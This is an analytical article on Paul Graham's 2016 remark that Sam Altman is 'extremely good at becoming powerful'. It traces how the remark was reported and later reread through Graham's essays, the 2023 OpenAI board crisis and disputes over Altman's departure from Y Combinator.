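# Paul Graham's remark that "Sam is extremely good at becoming powerful"

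## What Graham said in the 2016 profile

"Sam is extremely good at becoming powerful" is a remark about Sam Altman by Paul Graham, the programmer and essayist who co-founded the startup accelerator Y Combinator and picked Altman to run it after him. Tad Friend, a staff writer at The New Yorker, included it in his October 2016 profile of Altman, as one line in a passage about Altman's student days. Altman has since become much better known as the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed him in November 2023 and took him back five days later, and critics have since quoted Graham's remark as a warning.

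### Graham, Altman and Y Combinator

Y Combinator (YC) invests a small amount of money in very young companies in exchange for a small share of each, and coaches the founders for three months. It began in the summer of 2005 as an experiment. Graham wanted to find out whether young programmers could start viable companies. He gave applicants ten days to apply, received 227 applications and chose eight groups, according to The Next Web (2012). In *What I Did this Summer* (2005), he wrote that one promising startup out of the eight would have satisfied him, and guessed that three or four would succeed. In *How Y Combinator Started*, he later recalled thinking of the money as part educational expense, part charity.

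One of the eight was Loopt, a mobile app that told people where their friends were. Altman, then a Stanford student, had already accepted a summer job at Goldman Sachs when he saw Graham's call for applicants, he told LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman in an interview that Y Combinator (2018) released. Loopt never did as well as Reddit, which was in the same batch. The payments company Green Dot bought Loopt in 2012 for roughly $43 million, and Altman was "pretty unhappy" afterward, Fortune (2023) reported.

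Altman had stayed close to Graham throughout. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he says that he had an office near YC's, that he spent long hours talking with Graham and Graham's co-founder Jessica Livingston, and that Graham suggested he come to YC next once Loopt had found a buyer. He became YC's president in February 2014. *Sam Altman for President* (Graham, 2014) explains that YC needed to grow and that Graham did not think he was the best person to grow it. When Friend interviewed Graham, he had known Altman for eleven years and had handed YC over to him.

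YC held small stakes in independent companies, so its president could influence them but not give them orders. In an interview ten years later, quoted in *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (Sataua, 2026), Altman said of the job, "At best you can govern—you don't get to, like, rule."

Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016), posted in the week before the profile came out, introduces Altman as both president of YC and co-chairman of OpenAI. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research laboratory less than a year old, with Elon Musk as the other co-chairman, and would not release ChatGPT for another six years. Its founding announcement, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute (2015), listed a few engineers and scientists and said that backers had committed $1 billion, of which the laboratory expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the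 next few years.

### The passage

Friend's article ran under two titles, "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online, and filled thirteen magazine pages, according to Lashinsky (2016), in *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*. The print issue was dated October 10, but the article was online by October 3, when Business Insider India's *Tech billionaires are asking scientists for help* (2016) repeated a story from it. The article introduced the theme of power in its subheading, a question about whether the head of YC was fixing the world "or trying to take over Silicon Valley" (reproduced in getAbstract's *Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny*).

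Graham's remark appears in a passage on Altman's beginnings. The wording quoted here comes from Benjamin Hoffman's transcription in *Approval Extraction Advertised as Production*, a blog essay about Graham and YC.

Friend begins with Altman at Stanford, where he studied computer science for two years before he and two classmates left to work on Loopt full time. Loopt got into YC's first batch, Friend writes, because Altman "in particular" passed what YC people would later call the young founders' test: "Can this stripling manage adults?" Friend himself describes Altman as "a formidable operator" who was "quick to smile, but also quick to anger", and says that anyone who crosses him can expect a joke about ice-nine in their food. (Ice-nine is a substance from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that, Friend explains, annihilates whatever contains water.) Friend then introduces Graham as "noting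 Altman's early aura of consequence" and quotes his remark.

In that position, the remark describes the impression Altman made as a very young man. Friend has just been asking whether a student of about twenty could get grown employees to follow him, and the word "early" places the remark in that period. "Powerful" there means something close to personal authority, in that people with more experience than Altman took him seriously. The remark is not about OpenAI. Friend covered Altman's views on artificial intelligence elsewhere in the profile, where Altman himself spoke bluntly about who should hold power over the technology. If he were not involved, he told Friend, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*, a 2023 magazine profile, quotes that line back at him.

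The tense of the remark complicates this. Graham said "is" when Altman was 31 and had run YC for more than two years, and nothing in the remark limits it to 2005. The word "early" is Friend's. The passage also mixes tenses. Altman "was" a formidable operator, but the ice-nine joke is in the present tense, as something he still does. Friend used the remark in the part about Loopt to explain the young Altman, but Graham may well have meant it as a general verdict on someone he had known for eleven years.

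Graham contributes only one sentence to the passage. The anger and the joke about poisoning people come from Friend, who describes Graham as "noting" his point, a verb used for an observation rather than a complaint. Altman has since confirmed part of Friend's picture. He told Reid Hoffman that at 18 or 19 he was "infamously difficult to work with", and attributed this to setting expectations badly and not grasping that most employees have lives outside the company. That fits a hard-driving young boss with a temper, but it is not evidence either way about whether he wanted power, or what for.

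Benjamin Hoffman's essay quotes the passage right after an excerpt in which Graham congratulates YC on screening out jerks and bullies, with only an ellipsis between the two. Hoffman pairs them because his essay argues that Graham cannot see ruthless ways of succeeding. The contrast may be fair, but Hoffman, not Friend, put the two passages side by side.

People quote this sentence from memory, and its wording changes slightly elsewhere too. Nonzero's *Sam Altman Goes Full Emperor*, which opens with Graham's 2008 joke that Altman could become king of an island of cannibals, gives the 2016 remark as "extremely good at getting powerful", which has the same meaning.

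### The interview behind the quotation

Friend writes that Graham "told me" this, so it was a spoken remark rather than a line from an essay, which Graham could have weighed and revised. The printed passage does not include Friend's question. The remark is about talent if Friend asked what Graham had seen in a twenty-year-old applicant, but it could be a warning if he asked whether anything about Altman gave Graham pause. The passage also doesn't show whether Graham was laughing, or whether he went on to talk about the good Altman would do with the power or the risk of giving it to him. Graham's use of the word elsewhere helps only slightly. *Making Startups Powerful* (Graham, 2026) uses "powerful" as plain praise, but it is about companies and was written a decade later.

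Friend's account of his working methods gives some reason to trust the wording of Graham's remark. In The Politic's *Interview with Tad Friend, Staff Writer for The New Yorker*, from some years after the profile, he says he spends four or five months reporting a long piece and another month writing it. He tries to listen carefully and not say too much. He also says the magazine has a name, "source remorse", for the common complaint of sources who are unhappy to see a quotation in print even though they acknowledged saying it and the checkers confirmed it. None of this is about Graham in particular, but a magazine that works this way is unlikely to have invented or badly garbled a short direct quotation from a well-known person.

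In the same interview, Friend joked that he would like an algorithm to pick out the 85 good nuggets and throw away the 500 bad ones, and he recalled cutting a scene he had been happy with from another profile because it did not suit the flow. Whatever else Graham said about Altman would have gone through the same kind of selection. Friend also told The Politic that when actors read his stories aloud for the magazine's website, the voice is often nothing like the one in his head, and he supposed that thousands of readers were likewise hearing something he had not written. If readers can mistake the tone of Friend's own sentences, they could mistake the tone of Graham's spoken remark even more easily.

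By early 2018, a sympathetic reader remembered another scene from the profile in a way that Altman disputed. Reid Hoffman, who called Altman a good friend, told him he had learned from the profile that Altman sometimes brought a sword to interviews with founders. Altman said this was untrue. By his account, he was at home on a speakerphone call, late in a long day of meetings, and a Bronze Age sword he had bought in Europe had just arrived. He picked it up and fought an imaginary enemy while Friend sat watching. "You just kind of forget after someone's with you for weeks," he said. Altman was not sure whether the magazine had got it wrong, and he is hardly a neutral witness to his own conduct. Graham's remark comes with less context than this scene, only the half-sentence that Friend used to introduce it.

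### How readers took the profile in October 2016

The detail that spread that month was Friend's claim that two unnamed technology billionaires were secretly paying scientists to work on breaking humanity out of a simulated universe. Business Insider India reported it on October 3. *Tech billionaires convinced we live in the Matrix are secretly funding scientists* (Griffin, 2016) followed in The Independent three days later. That same week, The Guardian used the claim to introduce an article on whether the universe is a simulation, which the Oxford Martin School reposted. All three articles used the profile mainly as the source of the claim about the billionaires.

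Others paid more attention to Altman. On October 6, the San Francisco news site SFist wrote that he came across as a "slightly stilted savant". It quoted at length from the passages on his supposed Asperger's syndrome, his mother's account of his health worries, and his stock of guns, gold and gas masks for the end of the world. It was also sarcastic about OpenAI, suggesting that Altman and Musk flattered themselves by supposing they had so much power and responsibility. SFist did not use Graham's view of Altman and power, though it would have been relevant there. A week later, Enterprise's *The guy refounding one of the world's greatest accelerators* (2016) recommended the profile for its material on YC, whose graduates by then included eleven companies worth at least a billion dollars each.

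Lashinsky, writing in Fortune on October 18, did not quote the remark either, though he had spent about two weeks reading the article and called it "remarkable". These notices suggest that the remark did not strike journalists as news, but they are few, and some of their writers were looking for oddities, so they cannot show that nobody found it notable. The profile's subheading had already raised the possibility that Altman was taking over Silicon Valley, so a mentor's opinion that he was good at gaining power was not startling. Lashinsky reached much the same opinion on his own, calling Altman "a master networker" and "an empire builder". He recommended the profile highly but complained that it was "maddening" to see so many words devoted to a socially awkward futurist of 31.

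## Graham's other praise of Altman and an early critical reading

Graham had been praising Altman in print for years by the time Friend interviewed him. Those essays include the arguments surrounding the praise, so they are a better guide to his opinion than one spoken sentence. But he was writing publicly about a founder he had invested in, so the essays are unlikely to reveal any doubts he had.

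In *A Student's Guide to Startups*, an essay from YC's early years, Graham advised students to graduate before founding a company. He treated Altman, whom YC had funded straight after his sophomore year, as an exception because he was "a very unusual guy". Within about three minutes of meeting him, Graham had thought that Bill Gates must have been like this at 19, a comparison that has held up. He also called Loopt probably the most promising startup YC had funded so far, but he was wrong about the company.

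### The cannibals line

Graham (2008) made the joke about the cannibals in *A Fundraising Survival Guide*, an essay advising founders on how to raise money from investors. He ranked the difficulty of raising money as the second biggest cause of death among startups, after failing to make something people want. He described investors as skittish people who make big decisions about things they don't understand and base their opinions mostly on one another's. His fifth piece of advice is to be independent of them. Two founders in their early twenties might be profitable on as little as $2,000 a month. At that point, which YC called "ramen profitable", they may still want an investor but can do without one for now. Graham wrote that nothing attracts investors more than a startup that seems likely to succeed without them.

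He then wrote that when people at YC talked among themselves about startups they expected to do well, they said "those guys can take care of themselves", rather than that the founders were very smart or had a great idea. The qualities they cited were toughness, adaptability and determination. His example was Altman, who he said could be dropped on "an island full of cannibals" and would be their king by the time anyone checked on him five years later. Graham said that such a founder need not be profitable to convince investors that he will succeed with or without them, and that Altman had convinced them without being profitable.

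The line is about self-reliance, and that point only required Altman to survive on the island. Graham also makes him king, which is the part people remember. That changes the joke from one about a founder who doesn't need rescuing to one about a man who ends up ruling whomever he lands among.

TIME and Nonzero both quote the line but omit the less flattering sentences that follow it. Graham's proof of Altman's self-reliance is that investors believed in him, which Graham attributes to "deal-making ability", a talent he says he lacks himself. Founders without it have to rely on their numbers, so Altman could persuade investors without the revenue that others needed. Graham assumed that the investors were responding to a real quality in Altman. Perhaps they were, but Loopt's disappointing sale four years later is a reason to doubt that they could learn much about the company from it.

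### Force of will and the succession at Y Combinator

In 2009, Inc asked Graham for the five most interesting startup founders of the previous thirty years. In *Five Founders*, Graham (2009) picked the people who had influenced him most: Steve Jobs, the chief executive and essayist TJ Rodgers, Google's Larry Page and Sergey Brin (counted as one), Gmail's author Paul Buchheit, and Altman. He credits the others for their work or ideas: Jobs for his sense of design, Rodgers for his candid writing, Page and Brin for betting on hiring the best programmers, and Buchheit for three of Google's best ideas. Altman's entry doesn't mention his startup, Loopt. Graham had been told to leave out YC-funded founders, and he joked that Altman "can't be stopped by such flimsy rules".

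When Graham advised startups on design, he asked what Steve would do, but on strategy or ambition he asked, "What would Sama do?", using Altman's username. He wrote that meeting Altman had taught him that the "doctrine of the elect" applies to startups, a reference to the Calvinist belief that God has already chosen who will be saved. He added that it applies far less than most people think, and that investing in startups is not like picking winners in a horse race, but that a few people have "such force of will that they're going to get whatever they want." Of everything Graham published about Altman in these years, this comes closest to the 2016 remark. Graham says in general terms that Altman gets what he wants, but doesn't discuss what that might be or who might lose by it.

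In February 2014, Graham announced that Altman would take over YC. He argued that starting a startup was becoming normal, so there would be many more startups in ten years and YC would have to grow in proportion. He and Livingston thought Altman was better suited to growing YC than anyone else they had met in nine years. Graham also called him one of those rare people who are "fearsomely effective and yet fundamentally benevolent", conceding with "and yet" that the two don't usually go together. He had not vouched for Altman's character like this in the earlier essays. He may have felt that character mattered more in someone about to have power over other founders, but the only reason he gives is that early-stage investing requires both qualities.

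In a later autobiographical essay, Graham describes how the handover came about. He first asked Livingston, who didn't want the job. He and his three co-founders wanted YC to last and thought it couldn't under their control, so they agreed to let Altman reorganize it. Graham and Robert Morris would retire, and Livingston and Trevor Blackwell would become ordinary partners. Altman initially said no because he wanted to start a company that made nuclear reactors, but Graham kept asking, and Altman accepted in October 2013.

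If that account is right, the people who controlled YC pressed Altman to take the job that first made him powerful in Silicon Valley, and offered him generous terms, without his having angled for it. A suspicious reader could reply that good dealmakers often refuse the first offer, and that Graham is hardly neutral about his own choice of successor. Still, Graham evidently meant what he had written about Altman becoming king of the cannibals, since he gave up control of his own firm to him.

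In all of these texts, Graham treats the ability to get one's way as a virtue in a founder. That makes sense for an early investor, who profits when a stubborn founder keeps a company alive through the many things that could kill it. The obstacles in Graham's stories are skittish investors, a magazine's rules and imaginary cannibals, so the reader is happy to see Altman win. Graham doesn't consider how the same trait would look in someone with authority over people who had reason to resist him. In 2014, when that question was no longer hypothetical, he answered it by calling Altman "benevolent". Given this record, he more likely meant the 2016 remark as praise than as a warning.

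### How writers use the two quotations

The cannibals line was a joke about fundraising in an essay, and the remark comes from an interview eight years later. Writers have since used the joke in stories about Altman's power. Nonzero builds its account of his life around it, opening with the cannibals, having Graham "crown" Altman as his successor, and then describing YC as an island too small for Altman's ambitions.

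*CEO of the Year 2023* (Bajekal, 2023), a TIME profile published two weeks after the board crisis, quotes Graham's cannibals line on its own, as praise for the "strategic talent, ambition, and tenacity" he had seen in Altman. But several paragraphs earlier, the profile quotes an unnamed person familiar with the board's proceedings, who describes a pattern of "really seeking power in an extreme way". After that, Graham's joke about becoming king sounds like early support for the charge, although he made it about a 23-year-old with a phone app.

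The two quotations show that Graham held much the same opinion of his friend in 2008 and 2016, but since both come from him, they don't make the opinion any more likely to be correct. A writer who replaces the remark with the cannibals line also changes the subject from holding power to managing without help.

### Hoffman's argument in December 2019

Benjamin Hoffman's critical reading of Graham's praise predates the OpenAI board crisis by almost four years. GreaterWrong (2019), an alternative site for reading the rationality forum LessWrong, dates his essay December 15, 2019, and the first reader comment on Hoffman's own blog has the same date. Altman had left YC for OpenAI that March, though Hoffman still called him YC's current head.

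Hoffman was responding to a new essay in which Graham argued that school trains people to pass tests set by authorities, and that founders have to unlearn the habit. To Hoffman, YC was itself an enormous test, with its ten-minute interviews and its Demo Day, when founders pitch to investors. Altman comes in near the end of *Approval Extraction Advertised as Production*, as another case of Graham preaching one thing and doing another. The argument runs like this:

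1. Graham wrote that mean people fail, because meanness makes them stupid and good people won't work for them.
2. He then "selected someone with a noticeable mean streak to run Y Combinator". The evidence is Friend's passage about Altman's quick temper and the ice-nine joke, which ends with Graham's remark.
3. People can succeed by producing things, or they can succeed in zero-sum competition, where one person gains only what another loses. The two strategies are incompatible, and people who are good at one do badly in places that reward the other.
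4. Graham got rich by producing things, so he "blinds himself to the existence of adversarial strategies" and forgets about Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison, Steve Jobs and Uber's Travis Kalanick.
5. He therefore built an institution that rewards success of any kind, in a setting where adversarial strategies can grow faster.

Hoffman calls this "a case of fooling oneself to avoid confronting malevolent power".

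Hoffman has the order of events wrong. Graham wrote *Mean People Fail* in November 2014, nine months after he announced Altman's appointment and more than a year after Altman accepted, so he did not publish a principle and then break it. This does not clear Graham entirely, because he wrote in the same essay that Livingston had always noticed how consistently bad people failed as founders, so the belief was evidently around at YC before he chose Altman. But a simpler explanation than self-deception is that Graham didn't think Altman was mean. He thanked Altman, among others, for reading drafts of the essay, and people don't usually ask a friend they think is mean to check an essay against meanness. Hoffman could answer that this is the blindness he is talking about, but he could say the same about any friend of Graham's.

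Graham also acknowledges zero-sum success more than Hoffman suggests. He wrote that for most of history people succeeded by fighting over scarce resources, and that meanness was probably an advantage. He acknowledged that he only knew people in certain fields, such as founders, programmers and professors, and was willing to believe that successful hedge fund managers were mean. He claimed that startups usually win by racing ahead instead of attacking. Hoffman could more plausibly make the narrower argument that mean founders succeed more often than Graham allows. Jobs is a good example. In 2009, Graham put him first among the five founders and wrote about his sense of design, but didn't mention how he treated people.

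Hoffman quotes the remark as the last line of Friend's passage and never discusses it. It doesn't support his argument, because Graham doesn't say how Altman becomes powerful. The remark could describe someone who builds a product that millions of people want or someone who pushes rivals out of a company. Hoffman's only evidence for the mean streak is Friend's description.

A reader of Hoffman's blog objected to this within a week. Hoffman had originally written that Graham chose "a very mean person". The reader replied that one quotation didn't make that clear at all, and that Altman seemed from the profile to be a vegetarian who was serious about doing good. Hoffman answered, "Hitler was a vegetarian." The next morning he said he had toned down "very mean" to what he thought the article justified.

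Elsewhere in the essay, Hoffman quotes Altman telling the economist Tyler Cowen, "Someday we will fund all the companies in the world", or at least all the good ones. Hoffman takes this as a wish to make YC the only gatekeeper for new companies, rather than just the most important one. Altman may just have been talking big about growth, which Graham had hired him to pursue. But he states the ambition in his own words, which makes the quote better evidence about power than anything deduced from a joke about poisoning people.

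The essay drew 39 comments on LessWrong, so its audience was small compared with the one that took an interest in Altman after November 2023. One commenter on Hoffman's blog had read it years earlier and concluded that Altman was mean, but then spent about fifteen minutes in a group conversation with him and found him "a really nice guy". In March 2024, Hoffman warned against generalizing from being charmed by a public figure for fifteen minutes. The commenter later replied that they still doubted that one ice-nine joke proved meanness, but that the boardroom events and Altman's departure from YC had made them more inclined to see him as, "if not mean, perhaps ambitious/power-seeking."

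## The 2023 board crisis and the dispute over Altman's exit from Y Combinator

The board crisis that swayed Hoffman's commenter lasted five days. OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive on Friday, November 17, 2023, and agreed to take him back late the following Tuesday. Reporters began looking into his past, including how he had left Y Combinator, and Graham's opinion of him became news.

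### Five days in November

OpenAI was purely a nonprofit until 2019, when it set up a subsidiary that could raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and was supposed to run it for the benefit of humanity. The board could also fire the chief executive, which Altman presented as a safeguard. "No one person should be trusted here," he told a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, according to Bajekal's TIME profile. "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

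By that fall the board had shrunk from nine members to six. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three, who had jobs elsewhere and no money in the company, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Firing Altman required four votes, so the three outsiders needed Sutskever's.

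All four directors had been losing trust in Altman, at different rates. Two people familiar with the board's discussions told TIME that he played people off against one another and tried to make information flow through him. In October, Toner co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off. Altman was displeased. People with knowledge of the conversations said he then told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of a December 2023 New York Times story. McCauley called that claim "absolutely false", and an OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that Altman remembered the conversations quite differently. TIME's sources said this episode was one of several that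 convinced the four directors they could not supervise a man they didn't trust, but that it did not cause the firing.

The board voted in secret on November 16 because its members feared that Altman would rally his network if he found out. Their public statement said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Their lawyer had advised them to say little, and they gave no examples. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked D'Angelo whether there was anything nefarious, and D'Angelo said there was not.

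When the directors told Altman, he asked how he could help and promised to support the interim chief executive, according to the Times. He changed his mind within hours. Airbnb's Brian Chesky and the investor Ron Conway urged him to fight back, and the next day more than two dozen supporters came to his house to lobby the board from their laptops. Late on Sunday, Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman, and invited other OpenAI employees to follow. By Monday more than 700 of the 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter saying they might join them unless the board resigned.

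Under the final deal, Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and agreed to an independent investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined the board. The law firm WilmerHale finished the investigation in March 2024. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings and gave Altman his board seat back.

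### Why the old praise sounded different

Graham's essays had described Altman getting his way with investors and, in a hypothetical, with cannibals. Now he had got his way with the board that was supposed to be able to fire him, five months after telling an audience that its power to do so was important. To Bajekal, this made OpenAI's accountability look like "a mirage". A reader who came across Graham's remark after that would naturally think of the board, and might well take "extremely good at becoming powerful" as a warning that the directors should have heeded.

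The directors already had an opinion of Altman close to Graham's, but they found his ability alarming. One person familiar with their discussions told TIME that they kept their plan secret because, if Altman got wind of it, "he would bring the full force of his skills and abilities to bear."

Altman's return is weaker evidence of his personal power than it seems, because a less talented chief executive might have survived too. Nearly every full-time employee had a financial interest in OpenAI, and the company was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Some stood to make millions by December and feared that the sale would fall through. Microsoft had its investment to protect. The directors wouldn't explain themselves, so Conway could easily call Altman's offenses "nitpicky". *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*, written that week for the newsletter Read Max,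 asks how many employees signed the letter out of loyalty and how many just wanted their old jobs back.

But Altman had helped to create those conditions. He had led the move to a for-profit subsidiary and raised the money from Microsoft, and employees began to receive equity as a standard part of their pay. By the time the board fired him, many people stood to lose money if he left. The sequence of events doesn't show whether he planned it that way. OpenAI did need money for computing power, and by 2019 it had collected only $130 million of the $1 billion donors had pledged.

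### What people said about Altman and power

TIME interviewed more than 20 people in Altman's circle. Their accounts were mostly admiring, but four people who had worked with him said he could be slippery and at times deceptive. Two people familiar with the board's proceedings said he was skilled at manipulating people and had repeatedly been told he was dishonest in order to make people feel he agreed with them. They thought he was trying to consolidate power. One of the two was the source of the line about "seeking power in an extreme way". That person also called Altman "a really nice guy" and "not an evil genius", and said he cared about OpenAI's mission and about humanity.

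Writers who quote only the line about power leave out the source's belief that Altman meant well. The source thought he was still too hard to hold to account, which is a more serious argument for a strong board than an accusation of villainy would be. But the source was anonymous and close to a board that had just lost, and spoke when people were attacking the directors for giving no reasons.

Max Read, who writes the Read Max newsletter, thought Altman's chief skill was "being liked", particularly by important people, and that his main claim to fame before OpenAI was having impressed Graham so much that Graham put him on the same list as Steve Jobs. Read therefore treats Graham's praise as an example of Altman's charm rather than as independent evidence of ability. This is a fair challenge to anyone who cites the remark as expert testimony. If Altman is very good at winning over powerful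 older men, Graham may be one of those he won over. Read also quotes the technology journalist Eric Newcomer, who wrote that Altman seemed to have "an almost insatiable appetite to increase his own power and influence."

In the Times story, Graham goes further than his 2016 remark, which was about Altman's ability to become powerful, and talks about what Altman wants. Graham asks why Altman would work on something that won't make him richer. One answer, he says, is that many people do that once they have enough money, as Altman probably has. "The other is that he likes power." The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprint does not date the quotation, so it could come from before the crisis. Graham also offers liking power as one of two possible answers, in the tone of someone making an ordinary observation about a friend. Near the top of the story, the reporters apparently turn this into the claim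 that Altman "is driven by a hunger for power more than by money", which they attribute to "a longtime mentor".

Neither TIME, the Times nor Read printed the remark from the 2016 profile. Fortune quoted the cannibals line on November 21, and TIME quoted it two weeks later. But an exaggerated version of the 2016 remark was already circulating. On November 22, hours after the agreement, a blogger wrote that Graham had called Altman the best in the world at becoming powerful, whereas Friend's profile has only "extremely good". The blogger used this to support a theory that Altman had wanted full personal control of OpenAI from the beginning, but also thought Altman sincerely believed that his way was best for everyone. This may be the first time anyone applied the remark to the crisis.

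### How Altman left Y Combinator

Until the crisis, the usual story was that Altman had stepped down from YC in 2019 to run OpenAI. Fortune largely repeated this account on November 21, adding only that he left "amid a staff shakeup at the incubator". The next day, The Washington Post reported that Graham had fired him. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that Graham had flown from the United Kingdom to San Francisco to do it in person, according to *This Apparently Wasn’t the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired*, Al-Sibai's summary for the news site Futurism.

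Newcomer had reported a milder version a few days earlier. His single source said that YC had asked Altman to leave, and that he left with no affiliation, although the original plan was for him to become chairman or at least an adviser. Newcomer listed the grievances: OpenAI distracted Altman, he invested aggressively alongside YC, he wanted to expand YC dramatically and even open one in China, and YC's brand was becoming synonymous with him. Graham had hired Altman to make YC bigger, so some of these grievances were that he pursued that goal too eagerly.

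In December 2023 Graham told The Wall Street Journal that if anyone had fired Altman it was Livingston, but that "fired" was the wrong word because Altman agreed immediately. *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), a post on John Gruber's technology blog Daring Fireball, reproduces a fuller account that Graham gave on X in 2024. "People have been claiming YC fired Sam Altman," Graham wrote. "That's not true." By his account, Altman had been running both YC and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced that it would have a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, Livingston told him that YC should find someone else if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, and he agreed. Graham added that he and Livingston "didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other", and would have been fine with him finding another chief executive for OpenAI and staying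 at YC.

Graham's account is plausible, and he was there. It also explains why people at YC might remember a firing, since an ultimatum would have looked much like one if Altman had already made his choice. But the timing is awkward. According to TIME, Altman left YC in the same week that OpenAI announced its restructuring, in March 2019. If Graham means the public announcement, the conversation, Altman's decision and his departure all took place within a few days. He may mean that he and Livingston heard the news privately before then.

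### The New Yorker's second look

In April 2026, almost ten years after Friend's profile, The New Yorker published a much harsher article about Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, with a headline about whether he could be trusted. The reporters drew on memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, the former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Anthropic, and described them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported. Most of the people they spoke to thought that Altman had "a relentless will to power". The article also quoted someone from the same period as Friend's passage about the young Altman. Aaron Swartz, a programmer in YC's first batch who died in 2013, had told a friend that Altman "can never be trusted", though the reporters had his words from other people.

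Farrow and Marantz contradict Graham on Altman's departure from YC. They write that by 2018 several partners were so frustrated with Altman that they complained to Graham, and that he and Livingston then had a frank conversation with Altman. Afterward, Graham told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. In private, they say, Graham was "unambiguous" that Altman was removed because the partners mistrusted him. He once told YC colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time." The reporters cite several YC founders and partners, and documents from the time.

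They also report that Altman told some partners he would resign as president and become chairman. A YC blog post in May 2019 said that he was "transitioning to Chairman of YC". A few months later, YC edited it to say that he had stepped away from any formal position, and then deleted that phrase. A securities filing still listed him as chairman in 2021, which Altman says he learned only much later. He told the reporters that he had not resisted leaving, and he has said in depositions that YC never fired him. Graham's 2024 account of the departure doesn't mention the chairmanship. The edits suggest that the departure was messier than he described, but they don't prove that anyone lied.

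Graham replied on X within days. He repeated that he and Livingston had not removed Altman over the partners' distrust, and said he kept insisting on this because false accounts of his own actions annoyed him, not because he wanted to defend Altman. On the quotation about lying, he recalled that after Altman resigned, a YC partner said that he and some others had been unhappy with how Altman ran YC. Graham answered that Altman had assured him the partners were happy, and so must have been "either out of touch or lying to us." He added that YC presidents generally report that their partners are happy, and that Altman's successor had been mistaken about it too.

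If this is the conversation that the magazine's sources had in mind, the quotation leaves out the alternative and adds "all the time". Such changes can easily happen when someone repeats a remark from memory years later. Friend heard the 2016 remark from Graham himself, while Farrow and Marantz apparently got this quotation from colleagues, so its exact wording is less certain.

The harder conflict is about when Graham learned that the partners were unhappy. He says it was after Altman resigned, in which case their unhappiness can't have been the reason for the ultimatum. The New Yorker says partners complained to him directly by 2018. The magazine has several sources and documents, while Graham has a first-hand memory and an interest in how people see his choice of successor. In *OpenAI #16*, a newsletter post on the article, thezvi doubts Graham's claim that the magazine's account is false.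 On this point the magazine's version seems somewhat more likely, though its sources may have had their own grievances.

Graham also told the magazine that he and Livingston had no legal power to fire anyone and could only "apply moral pressure." This was because he and his co-founders had given up control of YC under the terms on which he persuaded Altman to take it over. Although they had given Altman his first big job, they could only ask him to leave it. They did so more than four years before OpenAI's directors fired him, and he left, whatever he thought about it.

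Gruber also notes on Daring Fireball that saying "we didn't want him to leave" is not the same as saying that Altman is honest. He writes that an unambiguous endorsement from Graham would carry "tremendous weight", and that Graham was conspicuously not giving one. Gruber may be asking too much of a few posts that answered a specific accusation. Still, the question in the magazine's headline was simple, and Graham, who had called Altman "fundamentally benevolent" in 2014, could have answered it in a sentence.

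### Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI

A month later, Gruber (2026) raised another objection, that journalists who quote Graham as a character reference for Altman should disclose that YC owns part of OpenAI. The New Yorker had quoted Graham several times on Altman's trustworthiness. An unnamed source who knew several OpenAI investors told Gruber that YC's share was about 0.6 percent. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that comes to a little over $5 billion.

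The stake was public knowledge by December 2023, when TIME mentioned that Altman had an indirect investment in OpenAI through his share of YC, and the AI critic Gary Marcus complained that Altman should have disclosed it. Its size is much less certain, since the figure comes from one unnamed person with second-hand knowledge. Gruber also writes that Graham "personally has billions of dollars at stake", which doesn't follow from his own figure, because the $5 billion is the value of YC's whole holding. Graham is one of four founders, YC has other investors, and his share is not public. Still, even a small part of the holding would be a lot of money, and Gruber is right that readers should know about it, though he doesn't claim that it makes Graham's opinion worthless.

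The stake gives Graham a reason to protect Altman's reputation, which makes his denials about the YC departure less credible. It also makes his silence about Altman's honesty more striking, since Graham would profit from vouching for it. The stake can't have influenced the remark, though, because OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares in October 2016. Livingston was among the donors who had pledged money to it, but she could not expect a return. Graham's interest at the time was in YC, which Altman was running for him.

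## How Hagey, Hao and critics of Altman's control of OpenAI use the remark

Two journalists published books about Altman and OpenAI in May 2025, a year and a half after the board crisis. Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, wrote a biography of Altman that traces his power to the favors he does for people. Karen Hao, who began covering OpenAI in 2019, wrote about the company and the people its growth harms, focusing more on what OpenAI takes from them.

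### Hagey on favors and debts

Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) is the first biography of Altman. Its publisher calls his return to OpenAI a demonstration of his "power to bend reality to his will". Hagey gave a more ordinary explanation of that power in an interview about the book, saying that Altman asks people what they need and then helps them get it, so much of Silicon Valley feels indebted to him. Altman calls this being helpful, while Graham, according to Hagey, calls it a way to become powerful.

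That is close to the remark, but it is Hagey's paraphrase of Graham, not a quotation from Friend's profile. It doesn't show whether the biography quotes the remark or says that Friend used it to describe Altman as a student.

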